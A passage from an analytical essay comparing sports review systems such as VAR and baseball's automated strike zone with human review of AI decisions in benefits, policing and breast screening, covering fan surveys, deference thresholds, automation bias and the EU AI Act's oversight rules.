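| The measurement is uncertain | A cricket ball that may or may not have hit the stumps | Yes | Better equipment, or a margin that matches the error |
| The rule's wording misses its purpose | An attacker offside by an armpit | No | A new rule, or a person who can judge whether the attacker gained anything |
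| Practice has always differed from the text | A driver one mile an hour over the limit | No, it would catch more such drivers | An open choice between the text and the practice, then a rule that says so |

Organisations can easily apply the wrong remedy. Faster cameras would have made officials more confident in the decision against Bamford. The thicker lines help when measurements are uncertain, but they serve the rule's purpose only by accident, because an attacker 6 cm ahead has gained hardly more than one 4 cm ahead. Letting officials judge the advantage would serve that purpose better but make decisions less consistent, since two officials could treat the same 6 cm differently.

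A margin can also hide a decision to enforce a rule less strictly. If a city tells drivers that its cameras allow for measurement error, but sets the allowance much wider than the error, it has in effect raised the speed limit without saying so. Drivers who know this can go faster than those who follow the posted limit.

### Designing a strike zone for cameras

Baseball faced all three problems when it automated the strike zone. Umpires began calling balls and strikes in 1864 to stop teams from wasting time. Games ended at sundown or curfew, so a team that was ahead could stall by throwing pitches that nobody could hit or by deliberately missing good ones. The zone was supposed to separate hittable pitches from the rest. Henry Chadwick, who shaped many of the early rules, wrote that a pitcher must throw a batter "such balls as he is accustomed to strike at".

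In the modern rulebook, baseball's strike zone is a three-dimensional box over home plate. Its top is halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and its bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured in the batter's stance. The rulebook also makes the umpire's judgment final, so for most of the sport's history the zone was in practice whatever umpires called. Television viewers first saw a rival version in 2001, when ESPN drew a computer-generated zone over its pictures.

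Wang and colleagues interviewed seven MLB executives and 11 fans, attended games and umpire training, and traced how the league arrived at the automated strike zone. The zone is a flat rectangle that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a batter six feet tall, that is about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, whether the batter crouches or stands upright.

MLB tried several other versions first. News reports sometimes disagree about when a change happened, and the table gives the earliest year Wang and colleagues found.

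| Year | Top of the zone | Bottom of the zone | Width | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Based on height | Based on height | 17 inches | Box |
| 2020 | No change | No change | 19 inches | No change |
| 2021 | 56% of height | 28% of height | No change | Flat, at the front of the plate or 10 inches from its back tip |
| 2022 | 51% of height | 27% of height | No change | No change |
| 2023 | Based on stance | Based on stance | 17 inches | Flat, at the middle of the plate |
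| 2024 | 53.5% of height | 27% of height | No change | No change |

The stance-based version of 2023 came closest to the written top and bottom, but the league could not apply it reliably with its cameras. The camera data had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, so the league put the top of the zone eight inches above the middle of the hips. It then went back to basing the zone on standing height, which officials can measure once, before the batter takes a stance. This rule change solved the measurement problem, and it also means that a batter can no longer shrink the zone by crouching.

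Fans wanted more action, so MLB set the percentages by looking for a zone that would lead to more balls in play. For a six-foot batter, the zone was about 20.2 inches high in 2021 and 17.3 inches in 2022. The smaller zone reduced strikeouts, but an increase in walks offset the reduction. The final setting, 19.1 inches for the same batter, produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing. The league chose the number for its effect on the game, and a pitch at 54% of a batter's height is no less hittable than one at 53%.

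Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology does not approximate a rule but "itself constitutes what the rule is". This helpfully corrects the idea that MLB simply automated its rulebook, and it explains why they want evaluators to ask how people experience such a system. But it goes a little too far, because if the cameras' calls defined the rule, they could never be wrong. League officials put the system's median error at 0.17 inches and are 99% confident that it is within 0.48 inches. MLB seems instead to have written a new rule that cameras could apply, and they apply it with a small error.

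ABS has no tolerance margin, so its measurement error matters for the closest calls. Half of its errors are larger than 0.17 inches, which means a pitch it places 0.1 inches outside the zone may have touched the zone.

### Curveballs that met the written rule

MLB's first trials, in 2019, used a box over the plate, as the rulebook does. Players called the zone "unique" and "uncomfortable" and complained most about curveballs, which drop sharply as they reach the batter. Home plate is 17 inches deep, and a ball falling at 10 degrees drops about three inches over that distance, slightly more than its own width. It can clip the bottom of the box at the front of the plate and be entirely below it by the back.

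A pitch only has to touch the strike zone to be a strike, so the system called these curveballs strikes, although umpires had typically called them balls. The calls followed the rulebook exactly, but they penalised batters for not swinging at pitches that were very hard to hit, which is the opposite of what the zone was for. More accurate cameras would not have changed the calls, and a reviewer who checked only whether the system had applied the rulebook correctly would have upheld them.

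The league dealt with the problem by asking umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive recalled umpires warning that if they called such a pitch a strike, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". MLB replaced the box with a flat zone, which it first tested at the front of the plate, where a dropping curveball could still catch the bottom edge. It later moved the zone back to the middle of the plate, where a ball falling at 10 degrees is another inch and a half lower. A curveball that only just touches the box at the front now passes under the zone, and the system calls it a ball, as umpires had all along.

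## Why do people reject review systems that make decisions more accurate?

VAR makes Premier League decisions more accurate by any consistent count of the KMI Panel's votes. But YouGov's *Premier League fans still say VAR is working badly* found that 59% of regular viewers thought it worked badly at the end of last season, while 26% thought it worked well. The 59% figure had not changed in two years, and 72% said VAR had made matches less enjoyable.

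Only 18% of these viewers would scrap VAR, while 68% would keep it with changes and 12% would keep it as it is. YouGov surveyed 434 adults (Charlesworth, 2026, *Survey finds VAR is still working badly*), so each figure could be out by up to about five percentage points.

A survey by the Football Supporters' Association (FSA), which represents fans in England and Wales, appears to show far more hostility to VAR. Chelsea Supporters Group's *FSA Survey* reports that 75.7% of almost 8,000 supporters did not support its use. Respondents chose to take part, and half go to more than 15 home matches in a typical season, so they are not typical viewers. The FSA also asked a yes-or-no question, so someone who wants VAR with shorter delays could answer "keep it with changes" to YouGov and "no" to the FSA.

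The two surveys had similar results on enjoyment. Charlesworth notes that more than 97% of the FSA's respondents rejected the statement that VAR made football more enjoyable. In YouGov's poll, 90% said it had made matches less enjoyable or made no difference.

Many football fans initially supported video refereeing. In 2017, before VAR arrived, 74.6% of fans in an FSA survey favoured video referees for game-changing decisions, according to The Independent's *Almost two thirds of football fans oppose use of VAR, survey finds*. By 2021, only 26% of more than 33,000 respondents supported VAR (CAS Trust's *Fans give thumbs down to VAR*). The samples and questions differed, but a fall of nearly 50 points suggests that many people who liked the idea disliked it in practice.

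### What supporters object to

In the Newcastle United Supporters Trust's annual survey this summer, 95% of members surveyed were dissatisfied with the time decisions took, 83% with VAR's effect on the experience in the stadium, 78% with its effect on watching television and 67% with the accuracy of decisions. The trust concludes that supporters dislike how VAR operates far more than what it decides. The order of the results supports this, but two-thirds is still a large majority, so faster reviews alone would leave many members unhappy.

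The delays are shorter on average than these answers might suggest. The Premier League told supporters' groups in October that the average VAR delay was 37 seconds this season, compared with 38 last season and 28 the season before. But an average can hide the long waits that people remember. For example, nine delays of 20 seconds and one of 190 seconds also average 37 seconds. The trust would like the league to publish the share of reviews that last more than a minute.

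Faster technology has not reduced the average delay. The league automated its offside lines in April 2025, which shortened offside checks. But the average delay was ten seconds longer the next season, probably because other reviews had become slower or more frequent.

Even a short review can spoil the celebration of a goal. In the FSA's 2026 survey, 91.7% of respondents said VAR had removed the spontaneous joy of celebrating. The VAR checks every goal, and supporters cannot know at the time which ones will stand. Suppose the VAR cancels one goal in 20, and doubt takes a tenth of the pleasure out of each celebration. Over 20 goals, supporters would lose as much pleasure as two full celebrations give, in return for one correction. Halving the length of reviews would do little to help, because the doubt begins as soon as the ball goes in.

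Goal-line technology gives the referee an answer almost immediately, and 93% of the same respondents wanted to keep it. Its popularity may not be due only to speed, since the technology also settles a question of fact. In YouGov's poll, 80% thought VAR worked well for confirming whether the ball had crossed the line and 58% for offside, but 58% thought it worked badly for penalties. Offside reviews can be slow too, so viewers seem to care what kind of question is being reviewed as well as how long the review takes.

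Another complaint is that VAR intervenes at the wrong times. The Newcastle trust asked members of its WhatsApp group about this before the October meeting, and 152 replied. 75% said VAR interferes in marginal calls, 62% said it misses clear errors, and 52.6% said both. Only two people, or 1.3%, thought it corrected clear errors without overreaching. The trust notes that the respondents were engaged supporters who chose to answer, so the percentages show strength of feeling but do not represent all fans.

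Moving the intervention threshold could not satisfy the people who gave both answers, because it would reduce one kind of mistake by adding to the other. Their complaint is that VARs fail to tell the two kinds of case apart, which is a problem of sensitivity rather than criterion. The league told the meeting that it would keep its high threshold because the people it consults broadly agree on it. That may be the right policy, but it does not address this complaint.

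### Why fewer errors can cause more anger

The management researcher Tabesh (2026) argues in *The World Cup's VAR fights* that precision can raise expectations faster than it removes doubt. If cameras can measure offside to the centimetre, supporters may expect the same certainty about penalties, which cameras cannot provide. People used to argue about what the referee saw, and now they also argue about when the VAR should have intervened.

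Supporters may also find a mistake that survives a review harder to forgive than one a referee makes in an instant. In football's early trials, video review cut wrong decisions from about 79 to 17 in every 1,000. If supporters resented each remaining error five times as much as an ordinary refereeing mistake, their total resentment would rise slightly, from 79 units to 85, even though nearly four in five errors had gone. The factor of five is only an illustration, and total resentment would fall with any factor below about 4.6.

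Researchers have found a related reaction called algorithm aversion. People can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs well overall, as Tabesh explains. Some loss of confidence is reasonable if they had expected no mistakes, but it becomes harmful when they switch to a person who makes more mistakes. VAR is an imperfect test of algorithm aversion because supporters are mostly watching people interpret video and may be losing confidence in those people.

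An early experiment suggests that checking a decision can itself damage a referee's reputation. Lalin Anik, a business professor at the University of Virginia, showed online participants a clear penalty, a clear non-penalty and a doubtful incident from the 2018 World Cup. As Anik and Newman describe it, some participants imagined that the referee had decided without VAR, and others that he had used it to confirm or overturn his call. Participants rated the referee lower when he used VAR, even if his first call was right. In the doubtful case, they rated him lower still if he changed his decision, whether or not the new one was correct.

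Anik's explanation is that a referee who stops to check looks unsure. But viewers in 2018 had seen little of VAR, and they may now regard a check as routine. Also, the experiment measured opinions of the referee, and someone can think less of a referee while considering the final decision fairer. Anik and Newman add that penalties rose from 13 at the 2014 tournament to 29 in 2018, which they take as support for the belief that referees take more risks with VAR as a backup. Some of those penalties may instead have been ones that referees missed and video officials caught.

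Psychologists call the fairness of the process behind a decision procedural justice. People tend to accept an unwelcome result more readily if they had a chance to be heard and think the decision-maker was neutral and consistent. A football supporter waiting for a VAR check has no say in it and may not know what the VAR is looking at. Making the decision more accurate does not change either of these things. This explanation fits the survey answers, although none of the surveys tested whether a fairer process would have changed them.

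### What baseball's challenges preserve

In 2024, MLB surveyed players and fans about how much automation they wanted. The most popular option in both groups was an intermediate level, according to league documents reported by Wang and colleagues.

| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpires call pitches, with challenges to the cameras | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires call every pitch | 38% | 30% |
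| Cameras call every pitch | 8% | 23% |

Most people in both groups therefore wanted the cameras to have some role. Wang and colleagues also conclude that players and fans would rather have umpires call every pitch than have the cameras do it. This is likely true of players but less certain for fans, because the figures seem to record only first choices. If three in five of the fans who preferred challenges ranked full automation second, it would narrowly beat human umpires in a vote between the two.

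Challenges preserve skills that full automation would make useless. One is pitch framing, in which a catcher moves subtly while receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike to the umpire. People in baseball admire framing as an art, though it can look like cheating to an outsider, and some catchers' careers depend on it. Framing may matter more with challenges, because a good catcher can also convince the batter that the pitch was a strike and not worth challenging. Deciding when to challenge is also a new skill.

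MLB executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation to a challenge system. Automation would spare them from having their mistakes shown to a stadium crowd.

MLB has also been good at presenting the system's decisions. After each challenge, the stadium shows an animation of about ten seconds that follows the pitch from several angles and ends with a close-up of the ball and the strike zone. One fan told the researchers that the system was "99% accurate", and another thought its margin of error "very slim", although MLB had published no official performance figures. Fans also praised the system for making correct calls, even though its strike zone differs from the one in the rulebook.

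Wang and colleagues interviewed only 11 fans, recruited through their own contacts, so we should not assume that all fans are so confident. Baseball fans rarely see the cameras make a mistake because they have no better measurement to compare with the animation, whereas football supporters can watch a replay of a tackle and decide that the VAR got it wrong. People may trust a system partly because its errors are hard to see, even if it makes many.

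### Votes on whether to have VAR

England, Sweden and Norway have all considered doing without VAR, and the outcome has depended heavily on who had a vote.

| Country and date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, April 2024 | Clubs and districts, through their stated opposition | No proposal to introduce VAR |
| England, June 2024 | The 20 Premier League clubs | 19–1 to keep VAR |
| Norway, January 2025 | The 32 clubs in the top two men's divisions | 19–13 to scrap VAR (advisory) |
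| Norway, March 2025 | The national federation's congress | 321–129 to keep VAR |

Wolverhampton Wanderers forced the Premier League vote on abolishing VAR. The club gave nine reasons for abolition, including the effect on goal celebrations, hostility towards officials and the length of reviews, according to the BBC's *Premier League clubs vote in favour of keeping VAR*. No other club voted for abolition. The league argued that VAR made decisions more accurate but needed improvement (Inside World Football's *Premier League clubs vote to keep VAR but demand improvements*). The 19–1 result is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for VAR than it appears, because the league was committed to paying for the system whether or not the clubs used it.

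Supporters have more power in Sweden because members own at least 51% of each club. Inside World Football's *Swedish clubs reject introduction of VAR into top-tier league* reports that the federation's president had favoured VAR but dropped the idea after 18 elite clubs and two districts opposed it. As of July 2026, Sweden's top league was the only one of Europe's top 25 without VAR, according to El Plural's *La liga sueca, el último resquicio de la esencia original del fútbol*.

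Swedish football has chosen not to use VAR. Its head of referees logs obvious mistakes in the top league and counted 41 occasions in each of two seasons when VAR would have intervened, or about one every six matches (Associated Press' *Video reviews have changed the face of European soccer*). Bersant Celina, a midfielder for the Stockholm club AIK, told the news agency that referees are "part of the game and they can make mistakes". Players and coaches have a reason to say so, because disagreeing with their club's members would look bad. The agency found more debate among the fans.

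Norway introduced VAR in 2023, before its member-run clubs had agreed whether they wanted it (The Washington Times, 2025). Protesters later threw tennis balls and fishcakes onto pitches. In the advisory vote, clubs that had played with VAR were 13–6 in favour of scrapping it, according to Josimar's *The house of Lise*. This means the clubs that had never used it were 7–6 in favour of keeping it. The result fits the English pattern of support falling with experience, though the numbers are small and the two groups may differ in other ways.

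The Norwegian football federation's board recommended keeping VAR despite opposition from fans and clubs. Its president, Lise Klaveness, acknowledged "strong arguments in favour of abolishing VAR" but said the board unanimously favoured maintaining and developing it (The News International's *Norway's FA defends VAR despite fan and club opposition*). Grassroots clubs, which do not use VAR, then decided the congress vote in favour of keeping it, according to Inside World Football's *Norwegian FA members vote to keep VAR*.

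The congress's vote to keep VAR did not settle the dispute. In Brann's *Går sammen i nytt initiativ mot VAR*, the Bergen club's chairman says it has joined Rosenborg, Lillestrøm and Viking in a new campaign. He cites a 2024 resolution by Brann's members against VAR, while accepting that a clear majority at the congress supported it. Nineteen top clubs have signed a proposal to scrap VAR, and the federation will consider the proposal in March (B.T.'s *Norske klubber gør klar til ny kamp om VAR*). The Norwegian opponents object to the process as well as to the reviews, because they have to use a system that they voted against and that most of the voters who kept it never use.

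### Do explanations and time limits help?

After the 2024 vote, the Premier League promised shorter delays, better training for VARs, more openness and stadium announcements, according to RNZ (2024). The referee uses these to tell the crowd the outcome of a review and the reason for it. Football's lawmakers agreed in March 2025 to add the announcements to the laws (FIFA, 2025).

In the FSA's 2026 survey, 58% of supporters wanted to keep the announcements. But the announcements come after the wait and do not explain a silent check in which the VAR found no reason to intervene. Television viewers already have replays and commentary, yet 78% of the Newcastle trust's members were dissatisfied with VAR's effect on watching at home, only five points fewer than were dissatisfied with its effect on watching in the stadium. Giving the crowd as much information as viewers get would therefore probably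 help a little but not win many people over.

A time limit would address the most common complaint. It was also the most popular change among the Newcastle supporters who replied in October. About 42 favoured it, slightly more than the 38 or so who wanted to scrap VAR. Most of those who named a limit suggested 30 or 60 seconds. The league objected that a complex decision, such as a penalty with a possible offside before it, might take 33 seconds to get right, and that a limit would be for IFAB to decide.

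That example is a reason to reject a 30-second limit but not a longer one. Even a 60-second limit would leave some errors in place. In football's early trials, the median review at the monitor took 62 seconds, so more than half of those reviews ran longer than that limit. Under a deadline, some of them would have finished sooner, but others would have ended before an error was corrected. The league could estimate the limit's effect by counting how many corrections in its own records took more than a minute.

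The league has also begun to publish more about how officials reach decisions. Scime (2026), in *La Premier League abre la "caja negra" del arbitraje*, describes three measures for this season. The league now publishes the KMI Panel's verdicts every week, where previously only clubs and refereeing officials received them. It also releases the words that referees and VARs used to justify selected decisions, and uses pictures and sound from a camera the referee wears.

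Recordings of officials' conversations could show supporters that a VAR considered the right question, even if they disagree with the answer. But a league that chooses which recordings to release could publish only the best ones and make its reviews look better than they are. Live broadcast would remove that choice, but IFAB's rules forbid it. The Premier League said in 2024 that it would keep lobbying for live video and audio during reviews (CBS Sports' *Premier League clubs vote to retain VAR after vote*).

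### Does admitting errors raise trust?

It is too early to tell how the weekly verdicts have affected trust in VAR. The FSA and YouGov surveys were done before the verdicts began, and there is no earlier survey of the same kind to compare with the October replies from Newcastle supporters.

The other evidence is mixed. If people lose confidence after seeing a system err, a weekly list of errors should make VAR look less accurate, at least at first. Baseball's animation seems to have won trust without revealing anything about the cameras' errors. But Sweden's head of referees records dozens of uncorrected mistakes a year, and the clubs' members still prefer to accept them. The members chose that arrangement, and nobody had promised them it would be accurate.

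Openness therefore probably makes people less confident that decisions are accurate, but makes it easier to believe that the organisation is honest. Surveys that ask only whether people "support VAR" cannot separate these two effects. A league could test this by randomly assigning supporters to see either the panel's verdicts or only the match highlights for a month, then asking both groups how often VAR is wrong and whether they trust the people who run it.

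How a league reports VAR errors should also affect whether supporters trust the system. A supporter who reads only about the week's worst mistake may conclude that VAR is getting worse. The panel's totals show that VAR errors rose last season but stayed well below their 2022/23 level. Publishing those totals beside each new mistake would let supporters judge the mistake against VAR's overall record, and lose trust only when that record justifies it.

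## Which of these findings apply when people review AI decisions?

The arithmetic of review is the same for AI systems as for referees. An overturn rate leaves out unreviewed errors, whether a person or an AI made them, and the threshold formula uses only probabilities and losses. The findings from sport about people and institutions are harder to apply to AI, because most of the evidence concerns first decisions made by people.

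### When the machine decides first

Some reasons for deferring to a referee don't apply to AI decisions. Football protects the referee's authority partly because players have to respect it for the rest of the match. A system that refuses benefit applications has no such authority to lose. Any reluctance its owner may have to admit mistakes is a poor reason to leave a refusal in place.

Referees also have to decide almost at once so that the match can go on, which is why the original call stands if the replay is inconclusive. A caseworker who cannot tell whether a refusal was right can often ask for a payslip or phone the applicant. Letting an AI decision stand because the review was inconclusive is therefore harder to justify when more evidence is easy to get and there is time to get it.

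Tennis officials called more balls in once players could challenge their calls. By contrast, a fixed scoring model gives the same answer to the same application whether or not anyone will check it, and changes only when its developer retrains or adjusts it.

### Errors that are hard to see and easy to repeat

Researchers could count tennis officials' mistakes because cameras had recorded where the balls landed. Many automated decisions have no such record. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the true, unbiased outcome of many oversight decisions is difficult or impossible to identify, which also makes it hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system. For such decisions, football's KMI Panel is a better model than the tennis cameras. Several people can judge a sample of cases and record how often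 they disagree.

The number of decisions is another difficulty. A VAR checks only a few incidents per match. An agency that makes two million automated decisions a year would need about 21 full-time staff to spend one minute on each, and about 420 to spend 20 minutes. Most decisions will therefore take effect without a proper human check, so the choice of what triggers a review matters even more than it does in sport.

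A flaw in software can also affect everyone in the same situation. Suppose a system gets 2,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, and 1,500 of those errors fall among 3,000 people who changed jobs during the year. The overall error rate is 2%, but the rate for people who changed jobs is 50%, so a reviewer who relied on the overall rate would trust decisions about them far too much.

People who review AI decisions should therefore not treat each one separately, as sport does. A referee who misjudges one tackle may judge the next one well, but a reviewer who finds one misread job change should look for the other 1,499. A second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake when checking the first.

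### Harm before review, and reviewers who know less

A football referee can usually correct a decision before play restarts, but some automated decisions do harm before anyone can correct them. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect whom the system wrongly identified, but only after the arrest.

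In sport, delay is an argument against review, but the risk of irreversible harm can justify holding an AI decision until someone has checked it. If a day's delay costs €2 and a wrong decision does €400 of irreversible harm, a check that reliably catches errors is worth the wait whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%, leaving aside the reviewer's time.

Video officials normally see more than the referee did, whereas people who oversee AI may detect less than the system does. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a medical system may detect patterns in an image that are invisible to the human eye. A doctor cannot check such a finding by looking at the image again and needs other evidence, such as another test.

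### When should a reviewer defer to an AI system?

Deferring to an automated system makes most sense when the system has a measured record on similar cases and the reviewer has no extra information. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, while a reviewer working from the same file is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is right in 77% of their disagreements. A reviewer who overruled the system every time they disagreed would lower the accuracy of the final decisions from 95% to 85%.

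The system's track record is much less relevant when the reviewer has information the system lacked, such as news from an employer that the applicant lost their job last week, or when the case is unlike those used to test the system. A high confidence score can't replace a track record unless someone has checked that the score is calibrated.

Deferring to a football referee is easiest to defend when competent judges disagree about the decision. The argument is weaker for an AI system, because a league has appointed the referee to make such judgments, while an organisation may never have decided openly which judgments to leave to software. Tabesh observes that AI moves discretion into choices such as which model to use and what error rate to accept, rather than removing it. If the organisation has made those choices openly, reviewers who leave defensible decisions alone can help it treat similar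 people alike, though the system's decision is no more likely to be right just because it came first.

### How well do AI models judge fouls?

*RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on refereeing, using 925 video clips from 11 sports and 6,475 multiple-choice questions written by about 30 certified referees. The best model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, answered 61% correctly. It identified the players involved 77% of the time but chose the right reason for a foul or penalty only 51% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

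The types of error a model makes are more useful to a reviewer than its overall score. Every clip in the main set shows something to penalise, so a model that always answered "foul" would do very well at detecting fouls. The researchers therefore also tested two models on clips of fair play, 20 from each sport.

| Model | Said "foul" when there was one | Said "foul" when there was none |
|---|---|---|
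| Gemini-3-Flash | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% | 13% |

Gemini-3-Flash found more fouls, but under the standard signal detection model it was no better at telling fouls from fair play. It had a lower threshold for calling a foul. The comparison is rough because the models could also answer "not sure". If a league used Gemini-3-Flash to check 1,000 incidents that referees had let go, 80 of which were fouls, at these rates it would flag 59 of the fouls and 347 fair challenges.

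The models were also easily swayed by the wording of a question. When asked what type of foul a clip of fair play showed, Gemini-3-Flash named a foul 64% of the time, even though "no foul" was an option. Suggestive wording raised the rate to 77%. A person who uses a model to check a decision should therefore not hint at the expected answer.

Adding sound raised the same model's overall score from 61% to 77%. But Xu and colleagues had found their clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", and they acknowledge that commentators' descriptions can act as shortcuts. The model may partly have repeated what a commentator said. If so, its answer would add little to a decision the commentator had already heard.

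### Breast screening in Germany and England

Germany's breast screening programme includes both orders of decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each set of images, and each chose whether to use an AI system. At least one of them used it for 260,739 of the women.

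The system tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before the radiologist read them. For the most suspicious ones, it raised an alert and marked the suspicious area only after the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. Radiologists could disagree with either result. If they remained suspicious after a conference with colleagues, they recalled the woman for more tests.

| | AI tagged the examination normal | AI questioned a radiologist's "unsuspicious" |
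|---|---|---|
| First decision | AI system | Radiologist |
| Cases | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Radiologists went against the first decision | 8,032 (5.2%) | 1,077 (48%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

Radiologists accepted alerts much less often than Premier League referees change their decisions at the monitor, but a much larger share of the alerts may have been mistaken, since only 9% led to a cancer diagnosis.

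The figures suggest different thresholds for the two kinds of disagreement. When radiologists overruled a "normal" tag, they recalled 1,885 women without cancer to find 20 with it. On these figures alone, that is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, whereas for the alerts the ratio is below two.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in practice. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. This is good evidence for deferring to the system on those examinations, although the study was observational.

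The "normal" tag may have made some radiologists less careful. They typically spent 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist saw the tags, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the system had rated normal. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group, although radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a conference. The cancer counts are small and radiologists chose when to use the system, so these results warrant investigation but don't prove that radiologists deferred to the tag.

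In an English study, reviewers undid much of what an AI system had added. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with AI on old images from 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then settled disagreements and, at one of the two centres, reviewed every recall. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

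Before these reviews, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65.4% of the cancers that doctors found over 39 months, along with 11.8% of women without cancer. Afterwards the figures fell to 49.2% and 3.2%. The reviewers prevented about 3,860 false recalls but dismissed about 117 flagged cancers, or one cancer for every 33 false recalls prevented. Their decisions were right only if missing the chance to find a cancer early does less than 33 times as much harm as a needless recall, and nobody had written down this implied threshold.

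The reviewers overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer or later developed it. They often had a reason to distrust it, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the system had correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place.

A second human review can also miss what a machine finds. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an additional AI check after the usual human reading found 11 more cancers, four of them in cases that had already been through human arbitration.

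A machine's own threshold can also go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system from the English study at 12 London sites without showing doctors its results (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had set its threshold using images from around 2016. In 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers made the threshold stricter, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

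### Reviewers who are not free to disagree

Public agencies provide less data on accuracy but more evidence about working conditions. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with referees at the monitor, that figure alone does not prove that officers deferred to the system.

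In Poland, the reasons for deferring are clearer. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated data matching to claim money back from welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because managers had set targets for the number issued. In both countries, a lower written threshold would have changed little unless managers had also let staff use it.

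### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 14 of the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The companies that supply these systems must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

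Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for raising awareness of the bias, although it arises in the organisation that uses the system. But under the European Commission's *Article 26*, that organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

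Article 14 requires only that oversight measures suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It does not specify how sure an overseer should be before overriding a system. Its closest equivalent to an intervention threshold is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Unlike a doubtful penalty decision in football, which stands, a doubtful identification is therefore rejected. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

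These duties do not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefit decisions. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

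The Supervisor's 2025 guidance is more practical, but it is not a legal interpretation and gives no numerical threshold either. It does advise organisations to tell overseers which kind of mistake to watch for most closely, and a threshold would rest on the same reasoning. For example, a bank may worry about blocking honest payments, while a hospital worries about missing cancers.

The EDPS also suggests having two people judge a case without seeing each other's answers, and testing overseers with planted cases. Security staff who screen X-ray images already take such tests. Software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable times, then shows the operator whether they caught each one.

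A draft European technical standard on human oversight may eventually add detail. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and it was open for public comment until October. Its headings include retrospective review, intervention after an alert and testing for automation bias. They also list disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately, but none mentions how sure an overseer should be.

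Neither Article 14 nor the guidance calls for a written numerical threshold for overriding a particular system's decisions. A general law sensibly avoids setting one for all systems, since no single number could suit both face recognition and benefit claims. But without a threshold for each system, an organisation could give its overseers an override button and training on automation bias and still leave each of them to guess when to override a decision.

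### What is the person there to do?

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that a person will supply whatever the machine lacks, but combining the two creates problems of its own. The paper uses the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

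A person who reviews AI decisions may be there to correct errors, keep the process working when the machine fails, treat those affected with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. These roles need different tests. We can judge someone who corrects errors by how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Someone who listens to an applicant and explains a refusal may do that job well without changing a single decision.

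Making the same person correct errors and take the blame can also make the corrections worse. Htin describes social workers who risk blame for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing bias if they follow an algorithm that discriminates. If an organisation punishes mistaken overrides more than mistaken agreement, its reviewers will intervene less often than the written threshold requires.

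Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and machine as one system, as they already do with railways and nuclear reactors. This seems right, because the failures in Poland and Australia came from workloads, targets and managers as well as from software. A clear role for the reviewer is only part of the remedy, but nobody can say which threshold the reviewer should use until that role is defined.

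### A worked example: automated benefit decisions

Suppose a housing agency's system decides 100,000 applications a year, refusing 30,000 and approving 70,000. The agency employs reviewers to correct errors. The figures in this example are invented.

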